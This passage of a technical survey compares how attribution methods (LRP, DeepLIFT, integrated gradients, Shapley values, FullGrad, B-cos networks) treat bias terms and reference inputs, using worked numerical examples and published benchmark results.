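Dividing by a small Δz is safe, unlike LRP's division by a small sum of contributions, because Δy approaches zero along with Δz and their quotient approaches the slope of the nonlinearity. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore use the gradient in place of the multiplier when the two pre-activations are very close. If the contributions are 0.06 and −0.06 and the bias is 9.9, Δz is zero, the ReLU's slope is 1, and the inputs get 0.06 and −0.06. LRP without the bias in its total would have to divide by zero. A ReLU's multiplier is its average slope between two points, which always lies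 between 0 and 1, so the rescale rule can shrink a contribution at a ReLU but can't magnify it.

The rule also cancels constants that are not stored as biases, such as the sigmoid's output of 0.5 at the reference z = 0. At z = 0.01, DeepLIFT's multiplier for the sigmoid is therefore about 0.25, compared with about 50 for LRP. Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference gives the same result as LRP if the network has no biases and its nonlinearities pass through the origin. The difference between the two methods in simple layered networks of this kind therefore comes from constants.

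A neuron that outputs zero can matter as well. In an example from the first DeepLIFT paper (Shrikumar et al., 2016), a hidden neuron outputs 2 when both inputs are zero, and the network's output is 0.5. When both inputs are −1, the neuron outputs zero and the network's output is 0.1. The gradient is then zero, so gradient × input credits neither input, although together they switched the neuron off. DeepLIFT divides the change of −0.4 between them as −0.13 and −0.27.

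The same paper reports a test on a network trained to recognize DNA sequences containing both of two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence shown, DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, while gradient × input missed GATA. The paper attributes DeepLIFT's better results to nonzero biases. That is plausible, but the paper did not compare networks with and without biases.

### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

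Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the actual input, has the formula

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. At each small step, the change in the output is the sum, over all inputs, of each input's change times its derivative. Adding up the steps gives f(x) − f(x′), so the method is complete. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points and recommend checking that the attributions add up to roughly f(x) − f(x′).

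The bias of a linear output has no effect on integrated gradients, since the derivative of a constant is zero. In a ReLU network, a hidden bias affects the result only by determining which neurons fire along the line from the reference to the input. The neuron with a bias of 9.9 fires along the whole line, so its gradient never changes and the inputs again get 0.06 and 0.04.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. SHAP, the version introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), starts from a base value, the expected prediction before any input is known. It reveals the inputs one at a time, credits each with the change in the expected prediction, and averages these changes over all possible orders. The output equals the base value plus the inputs' attributions.

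Many of these methods use the model's average output as the base value. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes this as more intuitive than using the output for a single reference, whose choice can be arbitrary. If the two inputs to the neuron with a bias of 9.9 contribute 0.05 each on average, its base value is 10. When they contribute 0.06 and 0.04, they receive attributions of 0.01 and −0.01. The method therefore explains the output of 10 mainly by the fact that the neuron nearly always outputs about 10.

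These methods also work well on the network that feeds neurons A and B into a final neuron with a bias of −12, where the rules that divide biases among inputs had problems. With a black reference, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both give pixel 1 about 0.06 and pixel 2 about 2.94, and Shapley values give 0.05 and 2.95. These values are close to the drops of 0.1 and 3 in the removal test, though that test favours these methods because it also measures from zero.

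### When the bias does not drop out

Pixel 2 contributes 5 to that final neuron but is credited with only 2.94, so the bias of −12 still affects the explanation. The bias is the same in both runs, but the final neuron is inactive for the reference and active for the actual input.

If a neuron's inputs contribute 2 and 1 and its bias is −1, its pre-activation is −1 and its output is 0 at the zero reference. At the actual input, its pre-activation and output are both 2.

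The pre-activation rises by 3 and the output by 2, so DeepLIFT's multiplier is 2/3. The method credits the inputs with 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3.

For integrated gradients, the pre-activation at a fraction α of the way from the reference to the input is 3α − 1. The neuron is inactive until α = 1/3, where the gradient is zero, and active after that, where the gradient equals the weights. The average gradient is therefore two thirds of the weights, and the inputs again get 4/3 and 2/3.

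Shapley values split the output differently. If the first input is added first, the output rises from 0 to 1, and the second input then adds 1. If the second input is added first, the pre-activation only reaches zero, so the output stays at 0, and the first input then adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives 3/2 for the first input and 1/2 for the second.

| Method | First input | Second input | Bias |
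|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, with a separate share for the bias | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| DeepLIFT and integrated gradients | 4/3 | 2/3 | – |
| Shapley values | 3/2 | 1/2 | – |
| Drop in the output when the input is set to zero | 2 | 1 | – |

The threshold of 1 is thus subtracted from the inputs' credit. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients subtract it in proportion to the inputs' contributions, while Shapley values subtract 1/2 from each input. Under both methods the credits add up to 2, so completeness is no basis for choosing between them, just as it was no basis for choosing how to divide a bias's share. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a similar conflict for the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), where integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁ and Shapley values give each input 1/2. They consider a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

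DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree here because the network has only one layer. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves them equivalent in that case. In deeper networks, DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients in one step. Ancona and colleagues found the approximation good in most of their tests, but not in recurrent networks with gates.

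For a neuron that is closed at the zero reference and open at the input, DeepLIFT's multiplier is z/(z − b), the same factor LRP uses to rescale contributions when it leaves the bias out of its total. With contributions of 6 and 4 and a bias of −9.9, both methods give the inputs 0.06 and 0.04. But the bias must be negative for the neuron to be closed at zero, so the factor is less than 1. Reference methods therefore still shrink contributions when the bias is negative, but don't magnify them when it is positive.

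A good argument for explaining only the difference from a reference input is that the input's credit then changes gradually when the output does. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a ReLU with one input of weight 1 and a bias of −10. At x = 9.99 it outputs zero, and gradient × input gives nothing to the input or the bias. At x = 10.01 it outputs 0.01, and gradient × input gives 10.01 to the input and −10 to the bias. DeepLIFT counts the threshold against the input and gives it 0.01, which is how much the input has raised the output.

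### Does the answer depend too much on the reference?

The main objection to these methods is that someone has to choose the reference, and a different choice can change the explanation of the same output. Srinivas and Fleuret raise this objection when they discuss the saturation example.

The ranking of the inputs can also reverse while the reference stays fixed, as it did for a small ReLU network earlier. Srinivas and Fleuret's own example is a function with jumps:

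- f = x₁ + 3x₂ if both inputs are at most 1
- f = 3x₁ + x₂ if both are greater than 1
- f = 0 otherwise

The reference is (0, 0). On the way to a point (a, a) with a greater than 1, both inputs first rise from 0 to 1, which earns x₁ a credit of 1 and x₂ a credit of 3. They then rise from 1 to a, which adds 3(a − 1) for x₁ and a − 1 for x₂. The totals are 3a − 2 and a + 2:

| Point | Output | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | Integrated gradients from (2, 2) |
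|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 4.5 and 1.5 | 2.5 and 3.5 | −1.5 and −0.5 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 6 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 0 and 0 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 12 and 4 | 10 and 6 | 6 and 2 |

All three points lie in the region where f = 3x₁ + x₂, so a small change in x₁ has three times the effect of the same change in x₂. Yet with (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients ranks x₂ first at (1.5, 1.5), ties the inputs at (2, 2) and ranks x₁ first at (4, 4). The ranking changes because the line from (0, 0) passes through a region where x₂ matters more, and that region takes up a smaller share of the line when the point is farther away. Neither linear formula has a constant, so a constant can't be the cause.

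The last column suggests a reply. With (2, 2) as the reference, the line stays inside one region and the attributions keep the ratio 3 to 1. "Why 16 rather than 0?" and "why 16 rather than 8?" are different questions, and x₂ plays a larger part in the answer to the first, so an explanation of a difference has to state the alternative. Someone who wants to know only what small changes would do can use the gradient, which needs no alternative.

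*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* interprets its own results as explaining only the difference from a reference input. It applies integrated gradients to a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations with chaotic solutions, and gets noticeably different maps from two references. It concludes that "neither picture is wrong", but warns that a variable may look important merely because its value is far from the reference. Sarpong and Commey show the same dependence on the reference for the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients gives each input 1/2, but with (1, 0) it gives everything to x₂, the only input that differs from the reference.

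Shrikumar and colleagues point out that gradient × input implicitly uses zeros as its reference, because multiplying the gradient by the input estimates how much the output changes as the input moves from zero. The choice of zero point can be a convention, since one can shift all inputs by a constant and adjust the biases to keep the output the same.

### Choosing a reference

Shrikumar and colleagues advise DeepLIFT users to choose a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They use all zeros for images of handwritten digits, because the background is black. For DNA, they use either the usual frequencies of the four letters or an average over shuffled copies of the sequence. For a clinician who wants to know what is unusual about a patient's stride, an average stride would make more sense as a reference than joint angles of zero, because an angle of zero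 doesn't mean the joint is absent.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with a score near zero, so that the attributions nearly add up to the output. They also say the reference should contain no signal. An image of a microscope, altered slightly to deceive the network, might score zero for "elephant", but the explanation would include features of the microscope. Biases can still affect the attributions when the reference scores near zero. The neuron with contributions of 2 and 1 outputs exactly zero for its reference, yet its bias reduces both attributions.

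Even a black image isn't a neutral reference for every picture. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates integrated gradients into two factors, the distance from the reference and the accumulated gradients. A black pixel is at zero distance from a black reference, so it gets no credit however much the network relies on it, which makes for a poor explanation when the photograph shows a black cat.

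Recent experiments disagree about how much the choice matters. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three references on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet18 network. It used a score called DiffID, which is higher when adding or removing the top-ranked pixels changes the network's output quickly:

| Method | Black image | Average colour | Blurred copy of the photograph |
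|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients, with an adaptive path | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Changing the reference nearly doubles the score of ordinary integrated gradients. It also changes the top-ranked method, which is the guided version when the reference is the average colour.

By contrast, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) found that most constant-colour references gave results close to those from black. But uniform noise reduced the overlap between the heatmap and the object by 31% for EVA-02, a transformer, and gave the best overlap of any reference for ResNet101, a convolutional network. For a text classifier, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) found that the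 results depended only weakly on the reference. The paper preferred zeros, partly because the classifier's output for them is low, which keeps the sum of the attributions close to the score.

These scores are hard to interpret because a test that removes pixels must replace them with something, and that replacement is itself a reference. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, gradient × input and integrated gradients are among the best methods if the test replaces pixels with zeros, but the plain gradient is among the best instead if the test uses uniform noise. A good score may mean only that the explanation and the test used similar references.

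Researchers have tried to make the choice of reference less arbitrary. *FRInGe* (2026) surveys methods that average over many references, often drawn from the training data. In particle physics, for instance, averaging over background events can give more meaningful attributions than using zeros as the reference. This suits physicists, who want to know why an event looks different from the background.

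A replacement unlike anything in the training data can change a model's output for that reason alone. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, reduces this risk by testing several replacements for each type of input and selecting the one that affects the model least. However, that replacement may not be the alternative the user has in mind.

### Two different totals

Reference methods and methods that list biases separately sometimes disagree because they divide different amounts. Sarpong and Commey note in their 2026 taxonomy that FullGrad divides f(x), whereas reference methods divide f(x) − f(x′). (Taken literally, their formula for FullGrad adds the biases' entire share to every input, which would count it once per input.) They conclude that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share a reference and their other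 assumptions.

The full-gradient decomposition, on which FullGrad rests, compares with an all-zero reference as follows:

| Example | Output | Full-gradient shares: inputs and biases | Output at zero | Inputs' share, measured from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron with contributions of 0.06 and 0.04 and a bias of 9.9 | 10 | 0.1 and 9.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Neuron with contributions of 2 and 1 and a bias of −1 | 2 | 3 and −1 | 0 | 2 |
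| ReLU(x + 2) + 2·ReLU(3x − 6) + 1 at x = 3 | 12 | 21 and −9 | 3 | 9 |

For the neuron with a bias of 9.9, the two methods give the inputs the same shares and differ only in whether they report the constant. For the neuron with a bias of −1, the totals are equal, but the inputs' shares still differ because the neuron is closed at zero. In the last example, the output at zero is 3, while the biases' share at x = 3 is −9. The base value of a reference method is therefore not the same as the biases' share, even when the reference is all zeros.

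## Networks without biases, and how much biases contribute

In a ReLU network without biases, the output at a zero reference and the biases' share are both zero, and most of the dispute over how to treat a bias disappears. Gradient × input is complete, as the scaling argument showed, and LRP gives the same numbers whichever total it divides by. Integrated gradients with an all-zero reference gives the same attributions as gradient × input. Shrinking every input by the same factor shrinks every pre-activation by that factor without changing its sign, so the same neurons fire all along the line from zero to the input. The gradient is therefore the same at every point on the line, and its average equals the gradient at the input.

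This is a strong argument for removing biases from the network. An explanation then needs only one gradient, with no reference input or rule for dividing biases to choose. It is less clear what the network loses without biases, and whether removing them eliminates all its constants.

### The cost in accuracy

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove a general form of the result in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. If f(αx) = αᵏf(x) for every positive α, with k at least 1, then integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient × input divided by k. Bias-free ReLU networks have k = 1, so the two methods agree. The product x₁x₂ has k = 2, so at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, gradient × input attributes 6 to each input and integrated gradients attributes 3.

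They then trained three image networks on ImageNet, each with and without biases. The ResNet-50 was a variant that needs no normalization layers.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Gap between the two methods with biases | Gap without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

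The gap is the average relative difference between gradient × input and integrated gradients. Pixels with almost no credit can inflate it, but it nearly vanishes without biases, consistent with the proof. Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy surprisingly minor, which is fair for VGG16 but less so for ResNet-50. There, the share of images whose correct class is missing from the top five predictions rises from 7.4% to 8.9%, about a fifth more errors. Hesse and colleagues advise checking each model before removing its biases.

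To test the attributions, they blurred pixels in order of attribution and recorded the network's score and accuracy. On the bias-free AlexNet, gradient × input, which needs only one gradient, did as well as integrated gradients with 128. When the least useful pixels were blurred first, both methods reached 7.38 on the measure that tracks the network's score, compared with 3.81 for a random order. The test supports using gradient × input in a bias-free network, but it doesn't show that removing the biases improved the method, because there is no result for gradient × input on the ordinary AlexNet.

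The time saved matters most when attributions are used in training, for instance to penalize a model for spreading credit over many inputs. Hesse and colleagues tested such a penalty on a small network that uses survey data to predict whether a person will be alive ten years later. A competing method, which averages over random reference inputs, needed about 32 references to match the bias-free network and did slightly better with more. On a ResNet-50, using 32 references would make training about 130 times slower.

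### Doubling the input must double the output

A bias-free ReLU network has to obey the scaling property everywhere (multiplying all inputs by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number), which limits the functions it can learn. With a single positive input, its output can only be a straight line through zero, so it could not learn from blood pressure alone that risk is high at both ends of the range and lower in the middle. With several inputs, it can compare them with one another but not with a fixed threshold. For example, ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂) is positive when x₁ is more than three times x₂, but no bias-free neuron is positive exactly when x₁ exceeds 3. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes describe the restriction geometrically, noting that the regions in which the network equals a single linear function are cones when there are no biases and polyhedra when there are.

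This restriction can be useful for photographs. Without biases, multiplying an image by 0.3 multiplies all class scores by 0.3, so the winning class stays the same. When Hesse and colleagues reduced the contrast of the ImageNet test images, the ordinary AlexNet lost much of its accuracy and the bias-free one lost none. They did this on normalized images, where zero means the average colour rather than black, so a pixel of exactly average colour gets no credit.

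With some inputs, a network without biases can reproduce the effect of having them. In the survey experiment, removing the biases had almost no effect on performance, and the encoding may be one reason. Hesse and colleagues describe the 118 medical attributes as one-hot encoded, which normally means that each possible value of an attribute such as sex has its own input, equal to 1 if it applies and 0 if not. For every person, exactly one of those inputs is then 1, so adding 9.9 to the weights of all of them has the same effect as a bias of 9.9.

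Gradient × input would credit that 9.9 to the person's sex. The network has no bias terms and the attributions are complete, yet an input that barely distinguishes one person from another gets nearly all the credit, as it did when LRP left the bias out of its total.

### B-cos networks

B-cos networks remove the biases and also change how a neuron adds up its inputs. *B-cos Networks* (2022) replaces the weighted sum with

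f(x; w) = |cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹ · ŵᵀx

where ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights, and B is a setting, usually 2. When B is 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. When B is larger, the cosine reduces the output unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the data.

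Suppose B is 2, ŵ is (1, 0) and the input is (4, 3). The input has length 5, the cosine is 0.8 and the output is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. A B-cos explanation counts the 0.8 as part of the weight and attributes 3.2 to the first input and nothing to the second. Gradient × input attributes 4.35 to the first and −1.15 to the second, which also add up to 3.2. Removing the biases has made both methods complete here, but they still divide the output differently. The gradient × input attribution for the second input is negative because that input turns the vector away from the weights, and setting it to zero would raise the output to 4.

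Layers of such neurons combine into a single product, W(x)x, where the matrix W(x) depends on the input. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025), which applies the design to image generators, calls this summary complete because there is "no implicit or explicit bias term".

Completeness in this sense is easy to achieve. For the neuron with contributions of 0.06 and 0.04 and a bias of 9.9, multiplying both weights by 100 gives an exact input-dependent linear summary, with the magnified attributions of 6 and 4. The cosine factor in a B-cos neuron, by contrast, lies between 0 and 1, so it can shrink a contribution but can't magnify it. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to networks that process graphs, also does not justify it by exactness alone. The paper notes that ReLU networks allow a similar rewriting, but that their weights do not generally show how closely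 the input matches them.

The usual input format for B-cos networks reintroduces a constant. Each pixel has six channels: r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g and 1 − b. Since r and 1 − r always add up to 1, equal weights on the two act as a bias, apart from the cosine factor, and the explanation credits the result to that pixel. The scaling restriction also no longer limits how the network treats photographs, because doubling all six channels never gives a valid input.

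Normalization layers can also add biases, so *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) modifies them to add none once training is over.

*B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts existing networks instead of training new ones. The method sets B to 2 and all biases to zero, then continues training. The inputs are normalized, so the two halves of the six channels cancel under equal weights and supply no constant. For a ResNet-18, accuracy on ImageNet was 71.2% with biases and 71.5% without. Localization, which measures how much of the credit for a class falls on the right picture in a grid of several, was 47.2% with biases and 87.6% without. Shrinking the biases gradually gave similar accuracy and, at the strongest setting, slightly better localization (91.2%).

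Across twelve architectures, the converted networks beat the originals in five cases, tied in one and did worse in six. The largest drop, from 80.9% to 77.3%, was for a ResNet-50 that started from unusually well-trained weights. These comparisons combine the effects of removing biases, adding the cosine factor and training for longer, so only the ResNet-18 comparison provides much evidence about biases.

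More recent versions cover other kinds of model. *B-cos LM* (2025) converts pre-trained language models, and *FaCT* (2025) combines B-cos layers with bias-free sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into separate concepts. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) reports mixed results. The built-in explanations of one B-cos variant scored 16.2 on a localization measure, against 14.1 for Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, on an ordinary network. On a stricter measure of overlap, they scored 4.6, against 15.6 for Grad-CAM.

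### Setting trained biases to zero

Most networks in use have biases, so it matters how much those biases contribute. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska set the biases of more than 20 trained ImageNet classifiers to zero without retraining them. Accuracy collapsed in the networks with batch normalization. Normalization adds implicit biases, and without them every later layer receives values far from those its weights were fitted to.

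Accuracy barely changed in six networks without batch normalization: AlexNet, CaffeNet, VGG16, VGG19 and two versions of InceptionV1. According to the main text, only CaffeNet lost more than 1%, but the caption to the measurements in the supplement names the Caffe version of InceptionV1 instead. One of these is presumably a mix-up of two similar names, but either way the other five networks lost less than 1%.

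Removing the biases from these six networks still changed their outputs. It multiplied all the class scores for an image by roughly the same factor, always less than 1. If scores of 20 and 10 drop to 16 and 8, for example, the network predicts the same class with less certainty. Accuracy can therefore stay the same while the number that an attribution method has to explain changes.

Another experiment in the supplement supports the result for the VGG networks, whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs and max pooling. Grabska-Barwińska multiplied the pixel values by up to 100, and VGG16 and VGG19 kept their accuracy. By the scaling property, multiplying the input of these networks by 100 gives the same class ranking as dividing all their biases by 100.

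Even networks whose performance collapses when their biases are removed can be trained to work without them. Grabska-Barwińska reduced the biases of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 to zero in small steps, training the weights after each step to keep the outputs close to those of the original network. For ResNet-50, the biases included the running means and learned shifts of batch normalization. VGG-16 recovered its full performance and ResNet-50 more than 99% of it. Grabska-Barwińska concludes that biases play a mostly superficial role in modern image classifiers.

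Biases appear to contribute substantially to class scores in the original ResNet-50. At any layer, a class score can be split into the activity of that layer, with each value multiplied by the score's derivative with respect to it, and the contributions of all the biases in later layers. For a photograph of a gazelle, the score was 18.3, but the activity part was negative at many layers, so the later biases must have contributed more than the entire score. If the activity part were −10, for example, they would have contributed 28.3. In the retrained network without biases, the activity part was 20.2 at every layer, which was that network's whole score.

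Sums like these can arise even where the network only passes a value along. Grabska-Barwińska suggests that biases let a ReLU network pass a value along with its sign reversed. For example, 10 − ReLU(10 − x) equals x for every x up to 10. At x = 2, the hidden neuron outputs 8 and contributes −8, while the output's bias contributes 10. Splitting the output at the hidden layer therefore credits the bias with five times the output of 2. Splitting it at the input gives the hidden neuron's bias a share of −10, which cancels the output bias's 10, and x gets the full 2. The negative sums in ResNet-50 therefore show that biases are large in the middle of the network, but they don't measure the local intercept.

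### Accuracy from the bias part alone

Wang, Zhou and Bilmes tested the local intercept directly. They trained networks with biases on three image datasets and wrote each class score for each test image as w·x + b. They classified the images by the full scores, by w·x alone and by b alone. For comparison, they trained networks without biases.

| How the images were classified | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | FMNIST |
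|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with biases, full score | 90.9% | 66.8% | 94.7% |
| Same network, only w·x | 71.5% | 40.3% | 76.1% |
| Same network, only b | 62.2% | 36.5% | 24.6% |
| Trained without biases | 87.0% | 62.8% | 94.1% |

On CIFAR-100, the intercepts alone reach 36.5% accuracy, almost as high as the gradient part's. Random guessing would reach 1%, since there are 100 classes. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes conclude from this that biases make a "non-negligible contribution to the correctness of predictions".

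The intercepts can classify images only because they vary with the image. If each class had one fixed constant, the prediction would be the same for every image. Much of the 36.5% therefore reflects information from the image, carried by which neurons fired. The result does not show that the stored constants could recognize over a third of the images by themselves.

VGG16 keeps its accuracy without biases, while the networks Wang, Zhou and Bilmes tested lose much of theirs without b, but the two experiments remove different things and use different networks and datasets. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes left b out of the final sum but kept the pattern of firing neurons that the biases had helped to produce. Training had fitted b and the gradient part to each other, so large errors in one may have cancelled errors in the other until they were separated. Setting the stored biases to zero lets the pattern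 change, and the gradient part changes with it.

When a network is retrained without biases, its weights can take over their role. If a neuron has a bias of 4 and one of its inputs is always close to 2, raising that input's weight by 2 replaces the bias. Hesse and colleagues suspect that their bias-free networks do something similar with the average activity of a layer. So a network can rely heavily on its biases even if another network, or the same one after more training, could do the task without them. An explanation of that network should still reflect its reliance on them. Training without biases did, however, lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points on both CIFAR datasets.

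### Constants in language models without bias parameters

Many large language models have no bias parameters in their main layers, but they can still learn nearly constant activations during training. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few activations were far larger than the rest, sometimes 100,000 times larger, and stayed nearly the same regardless of the input text. In LLaMA2-7B, these activations appeared in two fixed dimensions, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. Sun and colleagues conclude that they work as indispensable bias terms.

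According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), the constant spreads through attention. Once the massive activations have appeared, attention in later layers concentrates on the tokens that carry them, and those tokens add nearly the same vector at every position in the text. In LLaMA2-7B, the activity at the starting token is exactly constant if every text begins with the same marker, because the model processes text from left to right and nothing computed at the first token can depend on what follows.

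Sun and colleagues eliminated the massive activations by adding extra key and value vectors to the attention mechanism to act as explicit biases. This supports their interpretation that the activations had been standing in for a constant bias term.

Attention to the starting token can add a nearly constant amount to the output, as a bias would. An attribution method that accounts only for bias parameters will credit that amount to the token. Suppose a position gives 80% of its attention to the starting token, which has a value of 5, and 20% to the other words, which have an average value of 1. The output is 4 + 0.2 = 4.2. If the method holds the attention weights fixed, it credits 4 to the starting token, although that amount would be much the same for any text. The token acts like an extra input that always equals 1, but the heatmap shows it as part of the text. This may also be why, in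 Achtibat and colleagues' example about Mount Everest, the method with fixed attention weights concentrated relevance on the starting token.

Giving the constant to the marker does little harm if readers know what the marker stands for, because they can then treat its credit as a separate share for the bias. But an analyst who considers the marker uninformative may leave it out of the heatmap and rescale the colours. The remaining words would then appear at full strength, although together they supplied only 0.2 of the 4.2.

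## Whether a bias's share is a fact about the function

A language model can store the same constant in a massive activation or in an explicit bias. Similarly, two ReLU networks can have different biases yet give the same output for every input. An explanation of what these two networks compute should be the same for both, but an explanation of how each one computes it may differ.

### One function written in two ways

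The function x₁ + x₂ equals 2 at (1, 1). One can also write it as

ReLU(x₁ + 5) − 5 + x₂

which has a hidden neuron with a bias of 5, fed only by x₁, and an output bias of −5. The two forms agree whenever x₁ is at least −5, so they agree on every image with pixel values between 0 and 1. Subtracting a second neuron, ReLU(−x₁ − 5), from the longer form makes them agree everywhere. That neuron is silent at (1, 1), so it would not change LRP's results there.

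When LRP includes the biases in its totals, it gives each input a relevance of 1 in either form. In the longer form, the hidden neuron outputs 6 and receives a relevance of 6, x₂ receives 1, and the output bias receives −5. LRP then divides the hidden neuron's 6 between x₁, which receives 1, and the neuron's own bias, which receives 5.

Without the biases, the output's total is 6 + 1 = 7 instead of 2. The hidden neuron receives 2 × 6/7 = 1.71 and passes all of it to x₁, while x₂ receives 0.29. So x₁ gets six times as much credit as x₂, although swapping the two inputs would leave the function unchanged. With biases of 99 and −99, the ratio would be 100 to 1.

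The other rules give the following results at (1, 1):

| Method | x₁ + x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + 5) − 5 + x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, biases in the totals | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| LRP, biases left out | 1 and 1 | 1.71 and 0.29 |
| Dividing biases equally | 1 and 1 | 3.5 and −1.5 |
| Bias back-propagation, first rule, plus gradient × input | 1 and 1 | 1.03 and 0.97 |
| αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.29 and 0.29 |
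| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT from (0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The full-gradient decomposition assigns 1 to each input in both forms. For the longer form, it also lists bias shares of 5 and −5, which cancel, so the local intercept is 0 in both. Any two networks that compute the same function near an input have the same local intercept there, because they have the same output and gradient, which determine the intercept. The function therefore determines the local intercept, but not how it is divided among neurons, which depends on how the network is written.

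Nothing about the function picks out the number 5. The earlier example 10 − ReLU(10 − x), which equals x, is one case of a general form given in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*:

(1/w) · ReLU(wx + b) − b/w

for any nonzero w, provided b is large enough to keep the neuron active. (The paper prints the last term with a plus sign, apparently by mistake.) The two bias shares are b/w and −b/w, and they can be as large as one likes.

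A heatmap built from absolute values loses the cancellation. It would show 10 units of bias and 2 of input for the longer form, but no bias for the shorter one. FullGrad also rescales each filter's map, so its numbers would differ, but the longer form would still add bias maps that the shorter one lacks.

The full-gradient list changes whenever the output does, which Srinivas and Fleuret consider an advantage. But it can also change while the output stays the same, as it does if we replace the biases of 5 and −5 with 6 and −6.

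### Where the threshold sits

Sundararajan and colleagues propose an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires two networks with equal outputs for all inputs to get identical attributions. They argue that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, a definition that does not refer to the implementation. They also point out that training can end at different parameters for the same function, depending on the initialization, and consider it undesirable for attributions to differ for that reason.

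Their counterexample to LRP and DeepLIFT consists of two networks that differ only in where they subtract a threshold of 1:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) subtracts it after combining the inputs.
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) subtracts it from x₁ alone.

The combined part differs when x₁ is below 1, but then both networks output 0. At (3, 1) both output 1. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP and DeepLIFT give different attributions for the two networks and that integrated gradients does not. Working the example through shows that, for LRP, this depends on the missing bias:

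| Method | Threshold after combining | Threshold on x₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, biases left out | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| DeepLIFT from (0, 0) | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| LRP, biases in the totals | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

LRP passes the test for ReLU networks in general when its totals include the biases, because it then equals gradient × input, and the gradient depends only on the function. The counterexample is therefore a good objection only to the version of LRP that leaves the biases out of its totals.

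DeepLIFT has no such repair. It uses one average slope per neuron, so a threshold on x₁ alone shrinks only the credit of x₁, while a threshold after the combination shrinks both credits. Sundararajan and colleagues make the general point that the chain rule does not hold in general for these average slopes. Derivatives do obey the rule, so multiplying them through a network gives a result that does not depend on the steps in between.

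### Two ways to group a product

Multiplication raises the same problem without any bias parameters. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* examines the rule that Achtibat and colleagues use for products, a version of LRP's ε rule that gives each factor half of the relevance. At (2, 3, 4), the function x₁x₂x₃ outputs 24. If the network computes it as (x₁x₂)x₃, the rule gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which is then split into 6 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. If the network computes it as x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ gets 12 and the others get 6 each. In both cases, setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24.

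The paper also tests two attention networks without softmax on small images of handwritten digits. The networks share their weights and differ only in the order they multiply three matrices. The LRP attributions for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 1 for integrated gradients. But the invariance of integrated gradients did not make its attributions match the effect of removing pixels. Their correlation with that effect was −0.37, while the correlation for LRP was close to zero.

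The three-factor example has no bias terms, so it isn't evidence about the bias in LRP's denominator. But linearizing a product leaves a constant, which is an implicit bias. Gradient × input gives each of the three factors 24, for a total of 72, so the local intercept is 24 − 72 = −48 under either grouping. Halving the relevance at each product divides this −48 among the inputs as −18, −18 and −12 under the first grouping and as −12, −18 and −18 under the second. Again, the total depends only on the function, but its division depends on how the function is written. Dividing the −48 equally would leave each input with 8 under both groupings, which is also what integrated gradients gives from an all-zero reference.

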